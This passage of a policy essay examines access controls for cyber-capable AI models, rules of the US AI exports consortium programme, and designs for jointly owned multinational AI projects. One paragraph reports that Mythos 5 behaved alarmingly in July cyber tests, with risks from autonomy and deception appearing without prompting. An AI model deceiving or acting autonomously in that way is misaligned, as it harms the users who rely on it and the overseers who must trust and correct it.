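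Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Ferren cites estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months. If that lag is counted from Glasswing's launch in April, a Chinese equivalent would arrive between July and December 2026. If these estimates are about right, the case for waiting was fairly good in the spring but weakens every month.

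People disagree less about who needs protection. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced tools. Starting with large suppliers was sensible because a patch from Microsoft or Apple reaches most of their customers through an ordinary update, but it doesn't fix flaws in a program that a hospital wrote in-house ten years ago.

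The slow rate of fixes is a reason to keep access narrow for open-source projects, where more reports would mostly add to the backlog. It is a much weaker reason to limit access for organisations that can repair their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Many people can use a model's results without having direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can prompt a model directly, because they can steer it towards harm. Since August, customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. A person must approve each patch.

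A fixed product that lists the flaws in code a customer submits would suit the hospital, which needs to know about its own weaknesses and has no reason to develop exploits. The provider would still have to check that the customer owns the code, because a list of flaws in somebody else's software would help an attacker. A few specialists at the cyber agency would still need direct access, since a fixed product can't cover everything they study.

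The government might also have to pay for some of this access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, but Ferren warns that companies with shareholders may find such generosity harder to justify.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Identity checks, query filters and user limits work only while the provider runs the model. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried a limit built into the weights. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

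The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that a model can get good at attacks without being trained on text about them. Anthropic attributes Mythos's abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which developers will want to keep.

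A holder of the weights could also try to restore what Moonshot left out by fine-tuning the model on cyberattack material from other sources. This would probably take more data and effort than removing the model's tendency to refuse requests, but a state certainly has the resources to do it.

The limit also affects defenders, and nobody can lift it for a vetted user. A security team that runs Kimi on its own machines to investigate a breach gets the same weakened model as a criminal. A consortium that wants to give members copies of a model could still remove such material as a modest extra precaution. It should test the finished model's hacking ability before releasing any copies, because 81% is far too high to treat the model as harmless.

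## How the US export programme assigns roles in AI consortia

Through the American AI Exports Program, the US Commerce Department promotes packages of chips, data tools, models, security and applications to foreign buyers, and groups of companies apply to supply them. The department's April 2026 call for proposals is probably the most detailed set of government rules yet written for AI consortia. It covers the nationality of suppliers closely. For example, it bars models from Chinese developers, which would exclude Moonshot's Kimi however little hacking knowledge it contained. But it lets members decide who holds the weights and who may use what.

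President Trump created the programme with Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the order gave Commerce 90 days to set it up, and was meant to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from US adversaries. Commerce announced the programme on the 90th day but didn't accept proposals until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the government now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

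### Who has to be a member

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the terms for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing groups that don't need a buyer when they apply. Each group must be able to supply five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers and cloud services
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
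3. AI models and systems
4. Security for those models and systems
5. Applications, for example in healthcare or defence

For each layer, the company that supplies the most by value must be a member of the consortium. Other suppliers can remain non-members and work as subcontractors or local partners. One company can supply several layers and join several consortia. The call sets no minimum number of members, so a company able to supply every layer could apparently apply alone.

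One member acts as the anchor, which submits the proposal and is the government's single point of contact. The anchor must be an American company with experience of selling abroad and no foreign parent, so the US subsidiary of a Japanese company couldn't take the role. The nationality rules for the other members depend on what they supply.

| Part of the package | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Hardware layer | At least 51% US content by value |
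| Owner of the AI model | At least 51% owned and controlled by US persons or entities |
| Members supplying data, security or applications | Any country except a "country of concern" |

A consortium that makes reasonable efforts to show that its hardware has 51% US content gets a presumption in its favour, but Commerce can still reject it. Commerce can also designate a consortium that falls short. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. An American-designed chip made in Taiwan may therefore count for much less than its price.

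The model test depends on who owns the company that holds the intellectual property, not on where the weights are or who has a copy.

### Suppliers and models from countries of concern

The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under the Maduro regime, according to the law firm Pillsbury. No member, subcontractor or local partner may have its legal home or main place of business in one of these countries, or a majority owner from one. A 40% Chinese stake in a data-centre operator would apparently be allowed, but the same stake in a model developer might not be, because the wording for model owners leaves out "majority".

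Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* calls the exclusion of Chinese companies and technology "near total". Hardware may be the exception, because proposals must disclose hardware products and services from companies in countries of concern, which would be unnecessary if they were all banned. A Chinese company therefore probably can't be a subcontractor, but another company's server may contain its parts if the consortium discloses them.

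Compliance with the ban will also be hard to check, because a consortium doesn't have to name most of its subcontractors. It has to describe the two largest suppliers outside the consortium for hardware, data and applications, but not for models or security. A small security supplier that collects every member's logs could therefore go unnamed.

Under a separate test for open-weight models, a foreign company may own the model if an American company provides the deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. But Commerce won't designate a consortium with open-weight models from developers in countries of concern, which rules out DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Someone will surely want to offer an American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen, but the call doesn't explain how to treat one.

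The call comes closest to assigning control of a model where it puts an American company in charge of running and changing the model in the package. The buyer could still download the same weights and run or change the model without that company.

### Foreign companies as main suppliers

A foreign company can normally be the largest supplier only of data tools, security or applications. In exceptional cases, Commerce may let a "National Champion Enterprise" be the largest hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in packages for that company's home country.

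*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of Mistral, which could provide the models in a package for France. Mistral's open-weight models could be included in packages for more countries than its closed ones. If an American company deployed and supported them, they would seem to qualify for a package for Brazil without needing an exception.

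The name is easy to confuse with "national champions", the term *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* (Hindustan Times) uses for American companies that the government plans to promote.

### What members decide for themselves

A consortium needs no particular legal structure. Its proposal must explain at a high level who will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package, but the call sets out no preferred arrangement. The proposal must also describe the privacy and security measures and name the American or comparable cybersecurity standards they would meet. Commerce weighs all this when deciding whether a package serves the national interest. It could reject a package with weak security, but it gives applicants no minimum security standard.

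The call has no rules on who holds model weights, decryption keys or usage logs, or on members' access to one another's components, and later guidance adds none. In its *FAQs*, the Department of Commerce expects members to have agreements about their participation and encourages anchors to describe them. It was responding to a question about whether members had consented to join, and it doesn't prescribe what the agreements should contain.

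Designation does not exempt consortium members from ordinary law, including antitrust law, so members that compete elsewhere should be careful about sharing prices or customer logs. A proposal must identify anything that export controls may cover, which could include a model that finds software flaws. The call for proposals has no separate rule for such models, and a consortium could place one in the security layer alongside an ordinary firewall.

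Leaving this much open is defensible in a programme meant to promote exports, since a hospital system and a crop-forecasting service need different arrangements. But Commerce plans to offer buyers a menu of "vetted" packages, and a hospital might assume that the vetting covered who could read its patients' notes.

### A package with a Malaysian data centre

Suppose the developer in the invented consortium is American and leads a bid to sell its scan reader to hospitals in Malaysia. The Malaysian operator houses and runs the servers.

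| Layer | Largest supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | American server company | Must join; the layer faces the 51% content test |
| Data | American data-labelling company | Must join |
| Model | The developer | Must join; passes if at least 51% American-owned and controlled |
| Security | German company | Must join; its nationality is no obstacle |
| Application | British medical-software company | Must join; its nationality is no obstacle |

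The hardware layer costs $100 million, of which $70 million is for the servers and $30 million for the operator's services. The operator isn't the largest supplier, so it can join the consortium or remain a local partner. If its services count towards the total, as the call's definition of the layer suggests, the package needs $51 million of US content. All of that would have to come from the servers, so about 73% of their value would have to come from American manufacturing.

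Now suppose the operator buys the servers and rents out the computing capacity for $100 million. It becomes the largest supplier in the layer, so it must join the consortium, and the package needs the National Champion exception, which limits the package to Malaysia. The machines are still in the same building, and the same administrators run them. The call assigns roles according to who gets paid, but the operator's power to stop or divert the computing comes from its administrator rights, which are the same in both versions.

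The rules give even less guidance on the weights. The developer could store an encrypted copy in Malaysia and release the key only to protected machines, or it could give the operator a readable copy. Both arrangements pass the ownership test because the developer still owns the model. Commerce might object to the readable copy on security grounds, but the call includes no specific question about who would hold one.

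The operator could also have Chinese customers in the same building, since the call bars only Chinese partners. The November chip rule covers some of those customers and also requires a licence to send the operator its servers. Designation would give the licence application priority but wouldn't guarantee approval.

The call makes the anchor the government's contact but gives it no power over the other members. Before selling anything, the members should therefore agree in a contract who holds each copy of the weights and its key, who may read the logs, and who can cut off the hospitals' access and with how much notice.

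### The first 33 consortia

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded expectations, while former Commerce officials said the number was far lower than expected, according to a Politico report that GPPi cites. Under the timetable in the call, the last decisions would have come in late September, but Commerce announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November.

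Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that those 33 have only 19 anchors, because several companies lead more than one. The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Designation brings introductions to foreign governments, priority for export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but it isn't an export contract.

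*Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud platform, with Informatica handling data governance and AI agents using models from Salesforce and other companies. When one company supplies so much of a package, fewer disputes about access can arise between members. The other model developers would still want to know whether Salesforce will hold their weights or only send queries to their models.

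Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply as "on-demand" consortia, which are formed for a particular deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. They get the same kinds of support, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. An on-demand consortium would suit a buyer that already has a data centre or wants to keep its own security tools. But if the consortium supplies only chips and a model, the buyer's staff may have administrator rights over machines that hold an American company's weights. The developer would then need protection from its customer as well as its partners.

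### Whether the deals would happen anyway

In April, the International Trade Administration quoted its head, Under Secretary William Kimmitt, as saying he wants the next generation of AI infrastructure around the world to rest on American technology, standards and values. The concern behind this is China. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* says that Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and ZTE have used state-backed financing to build networks, data centres and AI systems across roughly 80 countries, and that their offer is always affordable and fully integrated. That is a decent argument for consortia, because a ministry without the engineers to combine parts from five suppliers may well choose whoever offers a finished system.

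In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil argue that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. In *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, consensusdrift expects consortia to drift towards easy markets and officials to favour deals that well-placed people want. GPPi adds that vague selection criteria leave room for cronyism.

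The first designations give the critics some support. Microsoft and IBM are already well known abroad, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. But the designations are less than three weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether they will lead to sales in countries where these companies had little business.

Even if many of the deals would happen anyway, the programme could improve them by attaching conditions. Money won't give Commerce much leverage to impose them. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) calculates that the two likely federal lenders have about $305 billion to commit over six years across all their projects. IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Faster licensing may be a better incentive, since Mondaq mentions reports of significant backlogs at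 Commerce.

### IFP's proposals

IFP published its recommendations in March 2026, a month before the call. The call includes some of IFP's proposals, mostly in a weaker form. IFP lists Winter-Levy as an author, so its report and the Just Security article aren't independent assessments.

| IFP's proposal | The April call |
|---|---|
| Accept US-operated cloud services as exports, and ideally favour them | Includes cloud services without favouring them |
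| Where buyers worry about sovereignty, favour local data centres and confidential computing | Leaves both to the consortium |
| Set baseline security for packages that give buyers direct access to a lot of advanced compute | Asks for a description of security but sets no baseline |
| Let American companies without foreign partners apply alone | Requires a consortium, with no minimum number of members |

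IFP prefers US-operated cloud services to chip sales because the operator can check its customers, record how much they use and cut them off. A company that sells chips outright gives up these powers. They are a good reason for the United States to favour the cloud, but a buyer could reasonably see them as a reason to want its own chips.

The security baseline, modelled on an existing Commerce scheme for approved foreign data centres, would include customer checks, usage records and compliance reports. Riskier destinations such as Malaysia might also need technology that verifies where the chips are. IFP would leave small shipments mostly unrestricted. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the programme, also calls for rigorous and consistent security rules.

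Commerce should probably adopt a baseline, because IFP's version would also protect weights held abroad, which the November chip rule doesn't cover. CNAS (2025), from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, recommends scaling safeguards to a company's position in the stack, so that a labelling company wouldn't have to pay for a building fit to hold frontier weights.

IFP argues that compulsory consortia leave it unclear who leads and how members share costs, risk and liability. Letting one company apply alone solves this for that company. For groups, Commerce could require a signed agreement on liability and on the custody of each component, so that the Malaysian hospitals would know which member they could sue.

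### What confidential computing can't promise a buyer

IFP presents local data centres with confidential computing as a compromise. The buyer's government gets jurisdiction over the site, and the hardware hides the buyer's data from the American company that runs the machines. Confidential computing could also let buyers test a closed model on local hardware without seeing its weights. IFP says this would help show that the model they tested is the one they will use.

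Buyers fear both American access to data held abroad and a supposed American "kill switch", according to CNAS (2026). Confidential computing helps with the first fear, because an operator under orders from Washington would have less readable data to hand over. It doesn't help with the second, since the operator can still switch the machines off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the US block on Anthropic's Fable strengthened foreign fears of a kill switch.

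CNAS proposes that American companies offer continued service in a crisis instead of control over a physical site. In its example, data residency rules in the United Arab Emirates limited Amazon's ability to use sites in other countries as backups. The argument is reasonable for wars and power cuts but much weaker for an order from the US government, which would also bind the company at its backup sites.

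An open-weight model on the hospitals' own machines is more useful in that case. CNAS also notes that countries increasingly see such models as the most practical way to avoid dependence on one supplier. A consortium could include one as a fallback, and the April rules would allow even a foreign-owned model if an American company supported it and it didn't come from a country of concern.

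## Proposals for AI projects owned by several countries

A country that buys an American AI package can negotiate over where the servers stand and who repairs them, but it has no influence over how the developer trained the model. Some researchers therefore want governments to build and own advanced models together. European organisations got access to Anthropic's Mythos on 2 June 2026, and ten days later the US government's order cut them off, which helped the researchers' case.

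In August, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argued in *Access is Not Safety* that guaranteed access would have solved only half of Europe's problem. A customer can't decide what behaviour a developer rewards in training, how carefully it tests a model or how fast it moves on to the next one. They pointed to cyber tests in July in which Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly. The UK AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. European users could do nothing to correct that behaviour.

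This is a good argument that access isn't enough, but a weaker one for joint ownership. The members could train their own model more carefully, but an American model that misbehaved could still harm them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also accept that a partnership wouldn't be safer by default.

Forethought, a research organisation, would instead have these countries keep as much economic and military leverage as possible. They would use it first to secure access to the best models, and later to make sure that any American or Chinese superintelligence refuses to help disempower them. That would cost much less than building a model. But to trust such a refusal, they would need to know a lot about how a foreign developer had trained its system, and customers now lack that knowledge.

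### Three designs and their gaps

People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts behind the name and finds no consistent view of the organisation's form or purpose.

Belfield wants the United States to lead a partnership with its allies and Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. That programme has three tiers of partner countries, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

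*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little scale to compete alone. They would share the cost of pre-training, the expensive first stage that gives a model its general abilities, and their companies would then adapt the model. Hatz co-wrote the plan, so the August article isn't independent support for it.

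*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution whose founding members would also include Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

| | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues | Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute | The partnership buys it jointly and keeps it in the United States | Members pool their data centres and build a few core sites; ownership left open | The institution, though countries that host sites might finance their own |
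| Who holds the weights | The partnership, perhaps with a licensee in each country | Founders decide; the plan assumes licensing for illustration | Anyone, licensed companies or only the institution, depending on the risk |
| Who decides on release | US government, after consulting allies | No rule | Board of member countries |
| What a junior member gets | Access and consultation, but no vote | Licence rights, possibly in proportion to its contribution | Lower-security research and cloud services, but no vote |
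| Exit or expulsion | Members may withdraw; no rule for copies they hold | No rule | Suspension or expulsion for misconduct; no rule for copies they hold |

Abecassis and colleagues deliberately leave many of these choices to the founders. That is reasonable for a short plan meant to attract governments, but the lack of exit terms could cause trouble later. A country that has paid for years will want something when it leaves, while the others will want to stop it from taking the model. Members would find it easier to agree on terms before anyone knows who will leave.

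Petropoulos and colleagues give the most detail about voting. Each country would have one representative on the board, with votes weighted partly by investment, and major decisions would need a supermajority. They leave the supermajority's size to negotiation, although it could determine whether the largest funder has a veto.

Suppose four countries pay 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the costs, and divide half the votes equally and half in proportion to payment. They then have 32.5%, 25%, 22.5% and 20% of the votes. If a release needs two thirds, any three countries can approve it. If it needs 70%, the three smaller countries fall short with 67.5%, so the largest can block every release alone. Strategic decisions might also need a supermajority of the founders, in which case countries that joined later could never outvote them.

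Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Scaling and Deployment Board would audit security and make recommendations on releases. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the institution was following its goals and publish part of what it found. Neither could stop the member countries from releasing a model. Petropoulos and colleagues defend political control by arguing that governments would otherwise exert their influence through unofficial channels. They are probably right, but the public would need to see the experts' advice to know when the politicians had ignored it.

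### What the projects would cost

Petropoulos and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by their own think tank that the institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a project that could reach the frontier would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would go towards buying and housing about three million advanced chips. Leicht also allows $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for keeping voters' support, for example through electricity subsidies.

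These estimates cover different things. Leicht wants to match a leading American laboratory, while Petropoulos and colleagues bet partly on new research into trustworthy AI. The estimates are so far apart that governments should decide which project they want to fund before they argue about voting rights. The think tank Brookings says no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, and suggests concentrating on uses where control matters more than cost.

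Leicht considers a cheaper project that stays slightly behind the frontier mostly pointless, because if the United States restricts its best models, a weaker one won't protect anybody, and if it doesn't, countries can buy access. This is too harsh, since a hospital that loses its American scan reader would still benefit from a year-old model. Leicht's argument is stronger for cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

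### Urenco shares plants and restricts know-how

Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges. The same technology can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so Britain, the Netherlands and Germany had to share it without letting it spread. They agreed on how to do this in the Treaty of Almelo in 1970.

Urenco's *Governance* describes separate structures for managing the company and for government oversight. The British and Dutch governments each ultimately hold a third of the shares, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, split the remaining third. The company's board runs the business. A Joint Committee of the British, Dutch and German governments considers security procedures, classified information, exports, technology transfers and changes in ownership, but is not involved in daily operations.

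According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), a separate company, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owns all the classified and proprietary knowledge that Urenco uses to design and make centrifuges. Urenco owns half of ETC. The French company Areva owned the other half, which now belongs to Orano. Urenco and Areva could both use the technology in their own plants while they competed for customers. The European Commission approved the venture on terms that forbid the owners to use ETC to pass each other commercially sensitive information about enrichment.

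New countries first had to accept the existing Almelo conditions. The United States did so in a 1992 treaty, so that classified information about a planned American plant could enter the country. France did so in a 2005 treaty, before the joint venture with Urenco could go ahead.

Much of the centrifuge arrangement would work for AI. A committee of governments could decide who may receive model weights and whether the hosting company may change owners, and leave the company to run the model. Requiring a treaty before any transfer makes even more sense for weights than for centrifuges, because nobody can recall a copied file.

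The separation between ETC and the plants is harder to reproduce with AI. A plant operator that wanted to make its own centrifuges would need the designs, a factory and probably years of work, whereas a company with readable weights can simply copy them onto a disk. An AI version of ETC would therefore have to run the model itself, or release decryption keys only to protected machines in its customers' data centres.

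Urenco's history also shows that one person can undermine a careful arrangement between governments. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan still had to build and operate the centrifuges, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

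Centrifuge plants are also difficult to verify. Urenco describes a project to turn a decommissioned plant into a centre where experts can test verification technology and train. AI consortium members could do the same with a small data centre, so that their inspectors could practise finding hidden connections and altered servers before inspecting a real one.

### CERN shares machines and publishes results

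Chatham House explains that CERN's members pooled money and expertise to build particle accelerators on a scale no single country could have reached. CERN makes its results public, so physicists elsewhere can use them too. Countries can join as full members, associate members or observers. Petropoulos and colleagues say that members commit to at least seven years of funding, after which they are in theory free to withdraw.

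A country that leaves CERN loses its say in running the accelerators but keeps access to the published physics, as everyone does. CERN therefore does not need to stop the country's scientists from taking findings with them.

A large computing cluster, like a particle accelerator, is expensive, stays in one place and is useless to a member that has lost access. Joint purchasing and long funding commitments would therefore suit a cluster too, but the members would have to replace its equipment sooner. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts four years on average, so a seven-year commitment would have to cover nearly two generations of chips.

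Model weights resemble CERN's results only if members are willing to publish them. Belfield points out that CERN's research has no significant military use and geopolitical rivals can take part in it. An advanced AI model could help a rival's army or intelligence service, so members would have much more reason to restrict access to it.

CERN also took almost four and a half years to set up, which Seifert counts from a speech in December 1949 to full ratification of its convention. An AI project that took as long would start with badly outdated plans. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead use a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form that let EuroHPC start operating ten months after it was proposed. But a fast legal start doesn't guarantee that the project will keep that pace. EuroHPC later had trouble hiring and had only 36 staff in 2023.

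### Whether shared control means nobody can take the model

The case for strict joint custody of the weights goes roughly like this:

1. Pooling resources gives members a say in the project.
2. A say requires shared control.
3. Shared control requires that no member can leave with the model.

C: Therefore, a project that pools resources to give its members a say must prevent any of them from leaving with the model.

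Pooling resources doesn't by itself give members a say. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but Belfield notes that the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Once they had shared their knowledge, they had little left to bargain with.

Countries keep more influence if the project needs their contribution repeatedly. A Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield expects the US government to keep most partners reasonably content even without giving them votes, because they could withdraw and take such resources with them. A country that mainly contributes cash can't rely on the threat of withdrawal, so it should insist on a vote before it pays.

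The second premise holds for decisions that a member can't accept losing. Britain's AI Security Institute had some influence over American models by testing them before release, but only as long as the American government allowed it to.

The third premise is too strong. A member that leaves with a readable copy of the weights can publish them or remove the safeguards, so the other members lose control of that model. They still control the shared chips and the next training run. If anybody can already download a similar model, the other members have lost very little.

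Denying the model to members who leave protects the consortium but makes junior members more dependent on it. Guaranteeing them copies of older models would reduce that dependence. The members could also split the newest model's weights so that none of them held the full set.

### The host already has the model

Measures that stop members from leaving with the model do not constrain the country that hosts it. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have the American national security community protect them. This would give the allies strong protection against foreign spies but hardly any against the American government. Belfield argues that the allies would still have leverage, because if the United States treated them badly, they could withhold talent, energy and parts of the chip supply chain, and perhaps start a rival project. Belfield admits that this threat has limited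 credibility, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

Leicht's project would exclude the United States and spread its offices and data centres over several countries, partly to avoid depending on one jurisdiction. It would still need American chips, and if the US government blocked them, the coalition would restrict exports of the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet and doubts that governments will ever approve the project.

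Spreading out the data centres would help the project survive if one host seized its site, but it could make the weights easier to seize. In federated learning every site has a full copy of the model, so a government that raided one site would get the whole model. If each site held different layers instead, the government would get only part of the model, but the sites would have to exchange data constantly.

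Distributed training is also slower. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say the methods have matured rapidly since 2023, but acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the most attractive ones at the scale of the largest models. Distribution doesn't add chips either, and they estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's operational AI compute.

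Abecassis and colleagues propose a compromise in which only a few members host core sites. Fewer governments could then seize the model, but the other members would have to trust the hosts.

Brundage argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that before the members pool their most advanced work at such a site, the world should be confident that nobody can remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. This would make it much harder for the host to steal the weights secretly. It wouldn't stop a government willing to send in the police and accept the publicity, so the machines would also need a way to erase the weights when the other members stopped renewing their permission.

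### More people to trust, and more people to ask

Every new member brings officials and engineers whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Belfield concedes that an allied project would be less secure than a national one, though more secure than a private company. One example of the risk is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project. But several of the other atomic spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have prevented the leaks.

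Belfield also replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and could demand similar security here. This is persuasive for a handful of countries with decades of practice, but less so for a broad coalition whose members have never vetted each other's staff.

The risk of theft depends less on the number of members than on what each one holds, since a member that only sends queries has no copy of the model for a spy to steal. Petropoulos and colleagues propose keeping sensitive research with in-house teams at a secure central facility and letting universities and companies across Europe do the rest. Partial members would never get access to the sensitive work.

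Brundage suggests going further and dividing the project's technical secrets among different teams, so that one defector couldn't take them all. Brundage acknowledges that too much secrecy could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Secrecy could also weaken the members' say in decisions, because a government can't vote sensibly on a training run that its experts aren't allowed to understand.

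Voting can cause dangerous delays. Belfield finds that unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding each risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted, and therefore expects the US government to make the decisions. Abecassis and colleagues want "accountability without paralysis" but don't propose a voting rule that would achieve it.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that an executive director make daily decisions and the member countries vote only on major ones. The countries would also agree in advance on extra checks that take effect when models reach certain levels of ability, so that they wouldn't have to redesign the institution in a crisis.

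The members could also make it easier to stop a training run or a release than to start one. For example, the security director could pause either for three days without a vote, while a release would always need a supermajority. A short delay usually does little harm, and nobody can undo the release of weights. This power shouldn't cover a model that hospitals are already using, since switching it off could hurt patients.

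### Terms for leaving

Leicht expects the United States to try to lure members away, for instance by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. Members would therefore irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure, and would lose their initial stake if they left early. Countries outside the core group could buy guaranteed access one level below members' access, without full voting rights.

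Financial penalties protect a project's funds better than its hardware, because a member that hosts a data centre could leave and keep the building, the chips and any weights stored there. This is a particular risk in the plan of Petropoulos and colleagues, where host countries might finance their own infrastructure and could plausibly claim to own it.

Petropoulos and colleagues would punish misconduct by suspending a member's votes, restricting its access to sensitive technology or, in extreme cases, expelling it. Their examples of serious breaches include unauthorised technology transfer. A country might already have the technology it wanted by the time the other members voted to expel it, so the project should be able to suspend access as soon as it has good evidence of such a breach.

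The founders could fill most of the gap with a few rules on withdrawal. A departing member would lose its accounts and keys on the day it gave notice, but could keep any older model that the project had already licensed to it. It would get part of its money back over several years, as long as audits found no unauthorised copies. A departing host would have to let the other members erase the storage and remove their share of the chips before it received any refund. A determined government could still hide a copy, but it would risk losing the rest of its refund.

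### Governing together and publishing the result

A project could avoid many of these disputes by publishing its models. The members would still decide together what to train, how to test it and who could use the shared compute. Garrido-Merchán develops the theory behind this approach from the study of commons, which are resources that a community manages under its own rules. A commons differs from open access, where anyone can take what they like and nobody has to maintain the resource. In a lasting commons, most of the people affected by the rules can help change them.

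Copying a model's weights doesn't use them up, but Garrido-Merchán argues that hosting, documenting and maintaining them still take money and labour, which the community has to provide. BigScience, a research collaboration, has already produced openly licensed language models using publicly granted supercomputer time. The AI Alliance is trying a related approach with Project Tapestry, whose members share a base model but control their own versions (AI Alliance, 2026).

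Publishing the model's weights makes it easy for a member to leave, because a departing member takes nothing that the rest of the world doesn't already have. It also protects junior members from being cut off from the model. But other countries could use the model without paying, so some members may wonder why they should contribute. Those that contribute would mainly be paying to influence the next model, such as which languages it handles well. The members would also lose the power to withhold the weights from someone dangerous, a power that Garrido-Merchán counts among the tools of governance.

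Publication is therefore a good choice for models that are hard to misuse, such as Flare, a planned model of particle collisions that CERN and the French developer Mistral announced in October 2026. According to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, the model will train on billions of simulated collisions and should replace some of the specialised programs that identify particles. CERN wants the partnership to serve the whole physics community. A criminal would have little use for Flare, but could do a lot of damage with a model that finds flaws in hospital software.

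The three-stage scheme of Petropoulos and colleagues deals with this by starting with publication and restricting models as they become more dangerous. But it would give member countries a financial reason to call a model too risky to publish, because licensed models would bring in funding and the institution could earn even more by running the most dangerous ones itself. The expert board should publish its own risk assessment before the member countries vote.
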